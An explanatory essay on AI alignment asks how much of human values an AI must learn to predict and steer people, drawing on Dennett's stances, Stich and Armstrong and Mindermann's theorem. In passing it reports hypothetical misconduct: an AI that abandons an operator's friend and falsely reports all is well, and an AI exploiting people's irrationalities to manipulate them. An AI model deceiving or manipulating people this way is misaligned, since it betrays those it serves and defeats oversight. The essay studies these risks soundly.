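# How much of human values an AI must learn in order to predict and steer people

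## The question, and four things one can know about people

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence that pursues what people intend. Writers in the field have long argued about how well a very capable AI would understand the people around it. Even an AI that didn't care about people would have a use for understanding them, because almost any plan involves people who can help or hinder it, and a planner that misjudges them will tend to fail. Many writers have gone further and concluded that a superhuman AI, friendly or not, would know exactly what human beings want. Whether this follows depends on how much one has to know about people to predict and influence them, and on what the phrase "what human beings want" refers to.

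### The genie that knows

The claim became famous through a different dispute, over whether a powerful AI with badly chosen goals is a coherent idea. In the story at issue, designers tell a machine to maximize human pleasure, and it puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thought the story was self-contradictory. He argued that a machine confused enough to take the drip for what its designers meant by pleasure would be just as confused about everything else, including whether a million amps through its own circuits would fry it, so it would never become powerful enough to threaten anybody. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, he later dismissed the whole family of such scenarios as logically incoherent. Bundy (2016), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, argued similarly that the machines to worry about are those that are too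 dumb, and that these endanger individuals rather than humanity.

Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in 2013 that a superintelligence could understand what people want and still not act on it. Suppose someone asks a superintelligence to fulfil their values and ends up standing in a heap of ashes. The machine was smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody built it to hate the person, so the remaining explanation is that it knew what they meant and had no motive to do it. This idea is known by the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care"; Bensinger has since said that he thinks the phrase is his, though not the idea. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) illustrates the same gap between understanding a goal and sharing it with the example of people who understand that natural selection "intended"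 sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway.

One proposal is to instruct the machine to adopt the right goals once it is clever enough to understand them. Bensinger objects that the programmers have to write that instruction into an early version that does not yet understand it, using whatever criteria they have managed to specify. The cleverer version then inherits those criteria, including their mistakes.

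Loosemore complained that this missed his point. He had in mind a machine that sincerely describes its goal, hears from everyone that the description is fine, and then does something that violates the description in every respect. Loosemore considers that machine broken, while his critics think it is working as built and never had the goal it described. People still argue about this question of motivation. The two sides barely differed about knowledge, since Loosemore's case depended on a capable machine understanding us and Bensinger readily conceded that it would.

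He hedged this concession, though, and the hedges are missing from the slogan. The genie should understand the wish, he wrote, "if it bothers to even consider the question". Superintelligence implies only that the genie's model of the world can include a person's true values, not that it already does. He also treated rewriting software and extrapolating human preferences as different skills, pointing out that humans have the first and lack the second. An AI might therefore improve its own code a great deal while remaining a poor moral psychologist, although he expected a sufficiently advanced one to be able to acquire both skills. He also doubted that understanding what people mean is a single problem, and thought it might be ten thousand unrelated ones. Yet he made the strong claim in the same few pages, writing right after the first hedge that the genie should understand your meaning better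 than you do.

### Why an indifferent machine would study people

An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips needs electricity, suppliers and permits, and some person can switch it off. According to a short essay published by Oxford University Press (2015), even Humeans, the philosophers who hold that reason serves desires and cannot set them, agree that every rational agent wants knowledge, because understanding the world helps with any goal. People are a large part of that world. A system that models them only because doing so serves its other goals is an *instrumental predictor*.

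A system can also acquire knowledge of people without reasoning that it would be useful. Developers train AI systems on tasks and keep the changes that improve performance. *Capability pressure* is training or selection of this kind, which rewards success at tasks regardless of the system's motive.

The clearest case is training on prediction. Take a man who smokes, and a program that has to forecast each morning whether he will buy a packet of cigarettes. On mornings like this one he buys eight times in ten. One might reward the program in proportion to the probability it gave to whatever then happened, but this goes wrong. A program that always answers "100 percent" earns 0.8 on average. A program that honestly answers "80 percent" earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the training favours overconfidence. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to *If Anyone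 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, works through the same numbers (it prints 0.64 for the honest answer, a slip that changes nothing) and gives the standard repair, which is to reward the *logarithm* of the probability. If the program answers *p*, its average score is now

0.8 ln *p* + 0.2 ln(1 − *p*),

and this is highest when *p* is exactly 0.8. The honest forecast averages about −0.50, a forecast of 99 percent averages about −0.93, and a forecast of 100 percent scores minus infinity the first time he walks past the kiosk. Developers train language models by the same rule, with the next piece of text in place of the cigarettes.

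Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that two good predictors with the same information will make much the same predictions, since there is one reality to check them against. Nothing comparable makes their goals converge. In the supplement's words, "Accuracy converges; steering does not," where "steering" covers all goal-directed action. A narrower sense is more useful for dealings with people, so here *steering* means choosing one's own actions so that people act as one's goals require.

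A companion page, *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, argues that the pressure to predict well pushes a program to learn much about the hidden causes of what it predicts. Suppose an internet transcript shows a student asking a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence before she answers. To predict her answer well, a program has to predict her thinking, which requires knowing what she knows and how she understood the question. This argument is persuasive for a novel answer in physics but less persuasive for the smoker, whose purchases a forecaster could predict very well from a few years of receipts without knowing that nicotine exists. The scoring rule scores only forecasts, so a hidden cause is worth learning only to the extent that it changes them.

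Hidden causes make more difference to forecasts when circumstances change. If the price doubles or the kiosk closes, the old receipts predict the smoker's purchases less well. Someone trying to change what the smoker does always has this problem, because he has to forecast the man's response to things nobody has tried on him yet. Steering therefore probably takes more knowledge than forecasting. We have to look at cases to find out how much more, because the convergence argument is theoretical and no experiment supports it.

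In 2013, Bensinger imagined an early AI system that understood little about people and would have to learn about them later, if at all. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that current language models start by training on an enormous amount of human writing, so they need some grasp of concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early on. He thinks this makes these concepts more likely to shape the models' motives too, but accepts that a model can understand them without being motivated by them. An AI may learn a good deal about human values because people write about what they value, even if none of its own goals require that knowledge.

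### Behaviour, stated values, operative motives, idealized values

"What we want" is a vague phrase, and research has done little to make it more precise. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values, relying on "preferences" as a stand-in. That stand-in is inadequate here, because there are at least four different things one might know about the smoker.

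His *behaviour* is what he does, such as buying a packet of twenty cigarettes on most weekday mornings, usually from the same kiosk. His *stated values* are what he says, approves or condemns when someone asks him now. He says he wants to quit, has told his wife so, and would vote for a higher tax on tobacco. Saying things is also behaviour, but it has a separate heading because his words conflict with his purchases. Someone who predicted his vote from his purchases would get it wrong, as would someone who predicted his purchases from what he says.

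*Operative motives* are the desires that explain what a person does now. In his case the main one is a craving for nicotine. A colleague with identical receipts might smoke for the ten minutes of company outside the office door. Someone forecasting sales could treat the two men as interchangeable, but they would respond differently if offered nicotine gum or told to work from home.

*Idealized values* are what a person would endorse after more information and reflection, under some specified procedure. The smoker might want not only to quit but to stop arranging his days around any craving. Or he might decide that two cigarettes on a Saturday are worth it to him. Nobody has observed the end of that reflection, and his conclusion might depend on who briefed him, how long he took, and whether he could smoke while thinking. Philosophers have proposed several procedures and do not agree on one.

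Someone can know one of these things without knowing the others. A pharmacologist could explain the man's craving in detail without knowing what he tells his wife. His wife might have a better idea than either the pharmacologist or the man himself of what he would settle on in the end.

Present approval and informed approval can differ even without any deep reflection. Soares imagines an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The AI can take the friend somewhere safe, or it can abandon the friend in a dangerous place, use the resources it saved to make the operator's life nicer, and report that all is well. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the second course, but he would reject it if he learned that his friend had been abandoned. So a system could know exactly what he would approve of today without knowing what he would want if he knew what it had done, or it could know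 this and not use it.

Knowing what someone means by a request is a separate kind of knowledge that draws on pieces of all four. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (Schneier on Security, 2026) points out that requests always leave most of what we want unsaid, and that a competent person fills in the rest from context or asks. A friend may still bring back hot coffee when you wanted iced, and the risk of such mistakes grows as two people differ more in age, culture and background. An AI agent could make a much larger mistake, such as buying a coffee plantation when sent out for coffee. Loosemore and Bensinger were mostly arguing about this sort of understanding. A machine that has it may still not know where its user's values would settle after years of thought. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* adds that people may find it hard to give sensible instructions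 to something much more intelligent than they are, whether or not it would obey. If our present concepts are too limited for this, our descriptions of what we want are poor evidence of what we would want after long thought.

### Worked out, or only within reach

A supermarket chain holds ten years of the smoker's purchase records, which show that he gives up smoking every January and lasts about nine days. If no analyst has ever run the query, then in one sense the chain plainly doesn't know this, but it already has the data and could find out within a few hours.

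*Represented knowledge* is what a system has already worked out, and *derivable knowledge* is what it could work out if it had reason to. Soares describes an AI that is trying to learn what people value but cannot tell which features of a situation matter to them. It might ask its operators about wind patterns for a week, and ask whether happy-looking people need to have brains only after everyone has lost interest. He notes that a system with a detailed enough model of people might be able to work out the answer from what it already knows, if the right question came up. He thinks the hard part is designing a system that asks the question and uses the answer correctly.

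An instrumental predictor works on whatever questions its plans raise. Thinking takes time and computing power, and it is not obvious why a paperclip maker would use either to work out where the smoker's values would settle after a decade of reflection if it only needs him to be outside the building at ten o'clock. This is the point of Bensinger's remark about whether the genie bothers. Arguments from intelligence alone support, at most, the conclusion that the system could derive the knowledge, provided that the data contain the answer and the system has the skill to extract it. For idealized values, someone must also have specified which procedure of reflection counts.

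The knowledge an AI represents is also not automatically available to anyone else. In a 2023 dispute over what GPT-4's grasp of human values showed, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* pointed out that an AI that merely understands those values might lie about them or keep quiet.

### The strong claim and its weaker relatives

The strong claim is that any superhuman AI, whatever its goals, would know exactly what we want. Read at full strength, this means that the system has already worked out people's idealized values, correctly and in detail. Several weaker claims are easy to mistake for it:

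- The AI would predict what people do and say wherever that matters to its plans, and might be wrong or blank about everything else.
- It would also know people's operative motives, at least where two people with the same habits and different motives would respond differently to something it might do.
- It would know what people would object to if they found out more, without knowing where long reflection would take them.
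- It could derive people's idealized values if it had a reason to, and it may never have had one.

Someone could accept all four and still reject the strong claim. The four also call for different evidence. If a program predicts or steers people while knowing nothing of their motives, then the task did not require that knowledge. But if a successful program does know their motives, it may not have needed to, since programs can contain much that a task never required, as a language model does after reading most of the internet. The difficulty of the task matters too. Selling a man his usual cigarettes takes very little insight into him, but that tells us little about what it would take to talk him into something he has spent his life opposing.

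## Dennett's Martians: does predicting people require attributing desires to them?

We usually predict people by asking what they want and how they think they can get it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett spent much of his career studying why this works so well and whether a sufficiently clever observer could do without it. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances.

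### The three stances and the recipe

Someone who takes the *physical stance* works out what the thing consists of and which forces act on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the materials and assumes the thing will do what its designer meant it to do. Anyone can tell from the dial when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This stops working when the thing can no longer work as designed, so someone who fills the clock with liquid helium has to return to the physical stance to predict what it will do.

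The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The recipe has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same considerations.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

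Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute to the agent all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A man who watched someone load a gun believes that the gun is loaded. He probably has no belief about the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers in the room, although he could easily count them. The predictor starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and revises downward as needed.

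To attribute desires, the predictor starts with those nearly everybody shares: survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. The predictor then adds desires for whatever the agent believes is good for it and whatever it believes is the best means to its other ends. Bizarre or self-destructive desires need a special explanation. "Ought" here refers to what a creature shaped by evolution could be expected to want in that situation, not to what it morally should want.

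Speech lets us attribute much more specific desires to people. Nobody would guess that a diner wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy unless he said so. But Dennett points out that speech also forces people to be more specific than their desires were. He imagines a waiter asking a customer who orders baked beans how many he wants. If the customer names a number, he then has some interest in getting that number, if only because he said it. So the values people state are evidence of what motivates them, and stating a value sometimes creates the motive.

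Dennett concluded from the recipe's success that anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and extensively has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense, because in his view there is nothing more to having them. He excludes trivial cases, where attributing beliefs and desires yields no predictions that we couldn't easily have made without it. For example, we could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying it wants to remain at the centre of the civilized world, but we already knew it would stay put.

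### The Martians and the telephone call

This last condition invites an objection, which Dennett credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose that beings of vastly superior intelligence arrive from Mars, and that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They predict everything from physics, without attributing a belief or a desire to anybody. On Wall Street they see subatomic particles instead of brokers and bids, yet they can say days in advance which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average. It seems to follow that, to the Martians, we are not believers at all, and that having beliefs is only a matter of how we look to observers with limited minds.

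Dennett denies this. He imagines a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict the exact motion of his fingers and the vibration of his vocal cords. But the market would have gone on just the same if he had moved his fingers in any of countless other ways, or if a colleague had placed the order. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. Dennett adds that at some points in human affairs, what people do next depends on whether they believe or want a particular thing, and their other differences don't matter.

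He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She greets the caller as "dear", checks that he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, asks him to pick up a bottle of wine, and tells him to drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop in the drive, and that two human beings will get out, one of them holding a paper bag with a bottle of alcoholic fluid in it. The Martian predicts the same, but he has to calculate everything that happens in between, including the car slowing at an intersection five miles away. Had it not slowed, it would have hit another vehicle, whose path the Martian had laboriously worked out over hundreds of metres. The Earthling knows nothing about the intersection. His success looks like magic to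 the Martian, who can't see how he knew that the human who got out at the shop would get back in.

Dennett points out that his own story is flawed because the Martian, by competing with the Earthling, already treats him as someone who has beliefs and wants to win. He suggests fixing this by having the Earthling learn the Martians' language and pass as one of them. He also concludes that the Martians might fail to see *us* as agents but must have the idea of an agent, since anyone who observes, theorizes and communicates has to apply it at least to himself.

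Dennett's argument shows that the Martians don't know which changes would have left the result the same, but their predictions are still always correct. They could even find out which changes these are by repeating their enormous calculation for each one. Predicting people therefore doesn't strictly require attributing desires to them. A predictor with limited resources might still need to, because the alternative takes so much calculation.

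### Counting what each method must track

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a more exact definition of a pattern. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Dennett's example uses frames of 900 dots, arranged in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, but random errors change some of the dots. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, but one can instead state the rule and list the exceptions.

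Suppose that stating the rule takes 100 bits. Picking out one dot among 900 takes ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A frame with nine wrong dots then takes 100 + 9 × 10 = 190 bits, about a fifth of the 900 bits in the full list. With eighty wrong dots, the total is 100 + 80 × 10 = 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing. A more efficient code for the errors can still save bits when more dots are wrong. If each dot has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, the errors take about 730 bits on average, which brings the total to about 830 with the rule. At 50 percent, no code helps, and the frame is indistinguishable from noise.

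Dennett's larger example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either on or off. At each tick, a cell turns on or stays on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, keeps its current state if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule patiently can predict the grid perfectly. One can also use the moving shapes that the rule produces to build a working computer that can play chess. By one estimate that Dennett cites, a machine of this general kind would need about 10¹³ cells.

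One way to predict the machine's next move is to apply the rule to every cell. Dennett speaks of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks. If "a few" means three, that is roughly 10¹⁸ updates, each of which requires checking eight neighbours. Another way is to look at the chess position and ask what a player who wanted to win would do. About 240 bits are enough to describe the board, since each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece.

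| Stance | What the predictor tracks | Rough amount | When the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Every cell at every tick | About 10¹⁸ updates | Never, if the sums are right |
| Design | The computer's symbols and states | Every step of the chess program | When stray debris breaks the machine |
| Intentional | The position, and what would help the player win | About 240 bits and perhaps half a dozen sensible moves | Also when the program plays badly |

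The last row leaves out some of what the predictor has to know, which includes how to play chess and which shapes on the grid stand for which moves. Dennett concedes that a person who simply looked at the grid would almost certainly never guess that the dots were playing chess. Once someone has found the right description, however, prediction takes vastly less work, and he thinks the reduction is just as large with people. Anyone can predict that a man will duck when a brick flies at his head, but nobody could do it by tracing photons from the brick to his eye and signals from there to his muscles.

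### Why an efficient predictor might need desires

No foreseeable AI could predict people the way Dennett's Martians do, because it could not measure every particle in a person's body, let alone calculate what they will all do. It needs shortcuts, so the question is whether every good shortcut involves attributing something like desires to people.

In the argument for yes, two men get Mrs. Gardner's call. One wants the dinner to go well and stops for the wine, while the other hopes the boss will leave early and drives straight home. A predictor whose internal state is the same for both men will be wrong about one of them. To be right about both, it must contain something that differs between them and corresponds to the difference in what they want.

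That something might only be two entries in a table of who does what. But such a table would need 10,000 entries to cover fifty people in two hundred situations, and it still wouldn't cover a new situation. A predictor could instead store one entry per person, recording what that person pursues, and one per situation, recording what each action would lead to. That makes 250 entries plus a rule for combining them, and a new situation needs only one more entry. A system that has to predict well with limited memory will tend towards this arrangement, in which each person's entry functions as a desire.

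Dennett reasons similarly about brains. A small increase in what a system has to handle tends to multiply its internal complexity, so he infers that the brain must have some compact, extendable way of representing things. He considers this a good reason to pursue the idea but not a proof, because it rests on nobody having thought of an alternative. The same caution applies here. The argument is also weak where situations hardly vary, as with the smoker's daily packet, because a table is enough to predict them.

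Language models offer a way to check this, since developers first train them only to predict text. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examined models' internal activity as they read short stories in which a character might or might not know what had happened. The researchers trained simple classifiers on this activity, which could detect whether a belief was true from the character's point of view and whether it was true from that of someone who knew everything. When the researchers altered the activity, the models' answers about the characters changed markedly, which suggests that the models were using this information.

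*SimpleToM* (Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models apply such knowledge. In one of its stories, a can of crisps has gone mouldy, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. Models had to say whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. Most models reliably identified what she knew, but they were often wrong about what she would do and even worse at judging whether it was reasonable. So a model can correctly infer what Mary believes and still not use it to predict her behaviour.

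These experiments predate current models and may well understate what those models can do. They also deal much more with beliefs than with desires. A reader of Mary's story hardly has to work out what she wants, because nobody wants mouldy crisps, and Dennett's rule gives that answer immediately. A real test of the argument would use cases in which people want different things, or want things they arguably shouldn't.

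### People who don't want what they ought to

The philosopher Stephen Stich thought such cases were common enough to defeat the recipe. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a much older essay reprinted in 2011, Stich (2011) objects that people are not ideally rational and that we can easily describe their lapses. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, we assume he is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or means to steal two cents.

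Desires raise the same problem. Smith is severely allergic to chocolate and knows that one taste will give him a week of painful hives, but he buys a bar at the checkout and eats it anyway. Brown collects spiders, which he doesn't even find pretty, and spends his holiday looking for one in the Nevada desert although he hates the heat. It would be strange to say that Brown *ought* to want the spider, but he plainly does, and anyone predicting where he will be in August needs to know that.

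Stich considers two defences. On what he calls the hard line, such cases are marginal, and evolution ensures that creatures mostly believe and want what they should. He replies that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids everything resembling what it ate will be wrong about most of those foods but may live longer as a result. The soft line keeps the ideal agent as a starting point and adds corrections for forgetfulness, poor arithmetic and so on. Dennett sometimes favoured this approach, though he insisted that everything we learn about particular people is added to a basic framework of rationality. Stich prefers the soft line but thinks we can drop the ideal agent. He thinks we measure other people against ourselves, which is why we understand the boy's mistake at once but are baffled by a safety officer who sees the red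 light, remembers that it means "evacuate", and doesn't think of giving the order.

Stich seems right about the recipe, and his examples seriously undermine the rule that people want what they ought to want. They do much less to weaken the idea that an efficient predictor needs to represent desires. Smith and Brown show that it needs to represent *more*, including desires no rule would supply and the particular ways in which people go wrong. If Stich is also right that we do this by comparing others with ourselves, then an AI with a very different mind would lack our shortcut and would have to learn our typical mistakes one by one from evidence.

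Allowing for mistakes creates another difficulty. Smith may want chocolate more than he minds the hives, or he may mind the hives more but lose his self-control at the till. Both accounts predict that he buys the bar. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later proved that, in general, behaviour alone cannot determine what a person prefers.

### More than one set of desires

Dennett accepted something close to this. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who have each worked out a set of beliefs and desires for a woman called Ella. Their accounts agree in outline and both predict her well. Each observer expects some errors and puts them down to noise. But they don't make the same errors, and once Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Jones can treat this as one of his expected errors, just as Brown did when he was wrong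 about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett holds that both accounts might predict equally well over the years, and that there would then be no deeper fact about which describes what Ella really believes and wants.

Many philosophers would resist that last step, and Brown's success in a matter of life and death does seem to count for more than one correct prediction among many. But whoever is right about the metaphysics, two efficient AI predictors could represent a person's desires differently and both do well enough for their purposes. Dennett also stresses that an observer may sensibly choose a crude pattern with many errors over a finer one that takes more work, depending on how much the errors matter to him. An AI that predicts crowds only to serve its other goals may have little reason to get any one person, such as Ella, right.

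*The artificial intentional stance*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, applies the point to machines. People may well explain each other by beliefs and desires because it is efficient, but their psychological models have changed over history, so efficiency clearly allows more than one model. A machine trained only to predict efficiently could end up with "an inhuman model of humans". The essay also points out that attributing a desire involves describing the world as well as the person. When we say that someone wants to eat a strawberry, we think of the strawberry as something to pick or buy and then eat. A machine whose best predictions come from chemistry would have no particular reason to divide up the world that way.

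In an online discussion of Armstrong's theory of human values, one commenter suggested that a machine searching its best predictive model for his values might attribute to him a desire to emit carbon dioxide. That desire would predict much of his behavior, since he breathes out all day and probably heats his home and travels by car. The error would show up if someone offered him an equally cheap and convenient car without the exhaust and he took it. A predictor that has to forecast people's responses to new offers will therefore tend to lose some of its strangest attributions, but one that never makes such offers could keep them indefinitely without its predictions suffering. The commenter suggested that a model may have to use human concepts to contain what he would recognize as his values, even if this makes its predictions worse.

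### Good enough to predict with

Suppose that an AI gets past all these obstacles and learns people's operative motives, the desires that in fact move them, described in terms they would recognize. It would know that Smith will buy the chocolate, that a discount will make him buy two bars, and that he will stay out of the shop if someone at the door reminds him of the hives. This is most of what one needs to sell him chocolate or keep him away from it.

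The AI could know all of this without knowing whether Smith, after thinking it over for a year, would decide that the chocolate was worth the hives. Dennett's recipe attributes the desires an agent "ought to have", but this "ought" comes from biology and circumstance, and a person may on reflection reject something on the standard list, as a monk does when he gives up comfort and procreation. A predictor will need to know about the monk's vows once he has taken them, since they change what he does. But if a person would take vows only after reflection he will never go through, those vows make no difference to the data, so a compressed model of him would leave them out.

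## Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem: inferring preferences from behaviour

Someone building a machine to serve Smith has to decide whether Smith eats the chocolate because he wants it or because his self-control fails. The usual technique is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers a person's goals from what they do. Most versions assume that people choose the best available action, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* what a program could infer about someone without knowing in advance how rational they were.

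### Splitting behaviour in two

A *policy*, written π, specifies what a person does in every situation she could be in. A *reward function*, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, which represents how much she wants it. A *planner*, *p*, is a procedure that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all of her reasoning, including her biases and lapses. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with her behaviour if

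*p*(*R*) = π,

which means that a person who wanted those things and reasoned in that way would do exactly what she does.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows π completely and can therefore predict the person perfectly. The observer only has to work out which planner and reward function produced π. Even so, the behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, because for every reward function there is a planner that ignores it and returns π anyway, and that pair is compatible.

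Suppose a woman buys a lottery ticket every Friday and drives without a seatbelt, and the only choices she ever makes are whether to buy the ticket and whether to wear the belt. Three strange accounts of her fit her behaviour perfectly.

In one account, she has no desires, and buying tickets and leaving the belt off are just things she does. Let *I* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, and let 0 be the reward function that gives every action zero. Then *I*(0) = π.

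In another, she is perfectly rational and wants the ticket and the unbelted drive for their own sake. Let *G* be the planner that always picks the action with the highest reward, and let *W* be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever she in fact does and 0 to everything else. The best action is then to buy at the kiosk and to leave the belt off in the car, so *G*(*W*) = π.

She could also be perfectly anti-rational, meaning that she hates buying tickets and driving unbelted and always picks the option she hates. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward before using it, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Substituting gives (−*G*)(−*W*) = *G*(*W*) = π.

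Most of us would say she wants money and a long life, but overrates her tiny chance of a jackpot and neglects her small chance of a crash. This account also has a mirror image, which we get by reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward. The numbers in its two rows below are only illustrative.

| Account | Buy ticket | Walk on | Belt off | Belt on | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
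| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows π regardless |
| Perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest number |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest number |
| Ordinary | −0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Aims for the highest but misjudges small chances |
| Ordinary, reversed | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Aims for the lowest and misjudges small chances in the same way |

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because π already covers every situation. Suppose a friend explains the odds to her and she stops buying tickets. This seems to show that she wanted money all along and had made a mistake, but she could equally be a perfectly rational person who wanted to buy tickets until she heard the explanation and then wanted not to, since *W* gives 1 to both choices.

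### Why simplicity does not settle it

When an absurd theory fits all the data, scientists usually reject it in favour of a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that favouring simpler theories, known as Occam's razor, isn't enough to infer preferences from behaviour. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity.

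Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes a program of a million bits. A short extra instruction applies its planner to its reward, which yields π. Another short instruction, such as "return this policy whatever the reward", turns π into one of the strange pairs. If these additions take 200 bits, that strange pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits. The same reasoning puts all three strange pairs within a small constant of the minimum. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so every pair has a counterpart with both signs reversed and almost the same length.

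The size of the constant depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the ordinary account of the woman is a single symbol and everything else is very long. The result applies to languages in which simple operations such as "pick the highest number" have short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann also found that the problem remains under the measures they considered that count running time as well as length.

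Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the ordinary account is more complex than the strange ones. They argue for this informally but do not prove it. An ordinary account has to state how large each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include that difference and thousands like it. The strange accounts need no such detail, because in them the person either never errs or errs as badly as possible every time. They add that people's judgments about what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions, which suggests that these judgments contain information that isn't in the behaviour.

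These arguments make it plausible that the ordinary account is complex, but people's behaviour is complex too. If people really do pursue goals with biased brains, describing the goals and the biases might be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. The ordinary account would then be roughly as simple as the strange ones, and a strict enough preference for simplicity might even favour it over its mirror image, which contains two unnecessary minus signs. Armstrong has conceded in discussion that two bits of information would rule out the three strange pairs. But he expects other pairs almost as strange to take their place, and thinks a programmer who excluded them all would in effect have written in the right answer by hand.

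### What a wrong account costs

If an AI trying to give the woman what she wants concludes that she is perfectly rational, it might buy her a thousand lottery tickets and remove the seatbelts from her car. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that, whatever an AI does, there is some reward function by which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. An AI that knows nothing about which reward function is hers can't rule that one out.

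The same error does not make an instrumental predictor less accurate. All compatible pairs return the same π, so they make the same forecasts and get the same score under any scoring rule. Training on prediction therefore does not favour the right pair. Armstrong argues in *Preferences as an instinctive stance* that a superintelligent AI could predict and manipulate people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational. "It would not be wrong," he adds, because in his view a preference is an interpretation we choose to place on someone, not a further fact about the world.

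Real predictors, however, don't start with π. They have to extrapolate from what they have seen, and operative motives help them do that. If a compact model can forecast whether the woman will stop buying tickets once she hears the odds, it probably contains something that tracks how strongly jackpots attract her, much as Dennett's recipe would suggest. But it need not classify that attraction as a desire or an error, since its forecasts are the same either way.

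The same is true of steering. Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, summarizes a paper in which he and Rebecca Gorman argue that knowing how people behave makes an AI more powerful whatever its goals, and that knowing their irrationalities lets it exploit them without giving them anything of value. They conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. This seems right as a warning, but an exploiter may not need to know which of a person's habits are irrational. If a lottery company knew what the woman would do after seeing each possible advertisement, it could choose the one that would sell her the most tickets. It would need to separate her wants from her mistakes only if it cared whether the tickets were good for her.

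### How people manage it

An obvious objection is that people infer each other's preferences all the time. The woman's friends think she wants to live and is careless about seatbelts. She would probably agree, and their view helps them predict what she will do.

Armstrong replies that her friends are not working from behaviour alone. He thinks evolution has given people similar machinery for reading motives, so different observers mostly reach the same conclusions about her, and she reaches much the same conclusions about herself. He and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for the beliefs built into this machinery about which parts of behaviour express preferences and which are mistakes. We hardly notice making these assumptions because the same machinery also produces our predictions. Armstrong compares this to explaining thunder as Thor's anger. People find that explanation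 simple because they already understand anger, but a program containing an angry god would be far longer than one containing the laws of electromagnetism.

He also thinks that the shared assumptions work only in typical situations. They would start to fail for people who had drastically modified their own minds, or for beings that were part human and part AI. They already differ somewhat between cultures. He cites a 1984 study which found that Americans tended to explain an action by the person's character, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances. He accepts that intuition is a good guide to a friend's preferences, but doesn't trust it for an AI that could make the world very unfamiliar.

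One commenter objected that the same reasoning would prove that computers have no files, since a physicist could simulate every transistor without mentioning files. The commenter suggested that we can talk meaningfully of values if we make a rough assumption, such as that people's actions usually serve their values better than most of the alternatives would. In the woman's case, this rules out the indifferent account, in which no action is better than any other, and the anti-rational one. To rule out the account in which she wants lottery tickets for their own sake, we need a further assumption, perhaps that people judge small probabilities badly. The commenter's proposal is itself a normative assumption, and Armstrong would agree that we have to make some.

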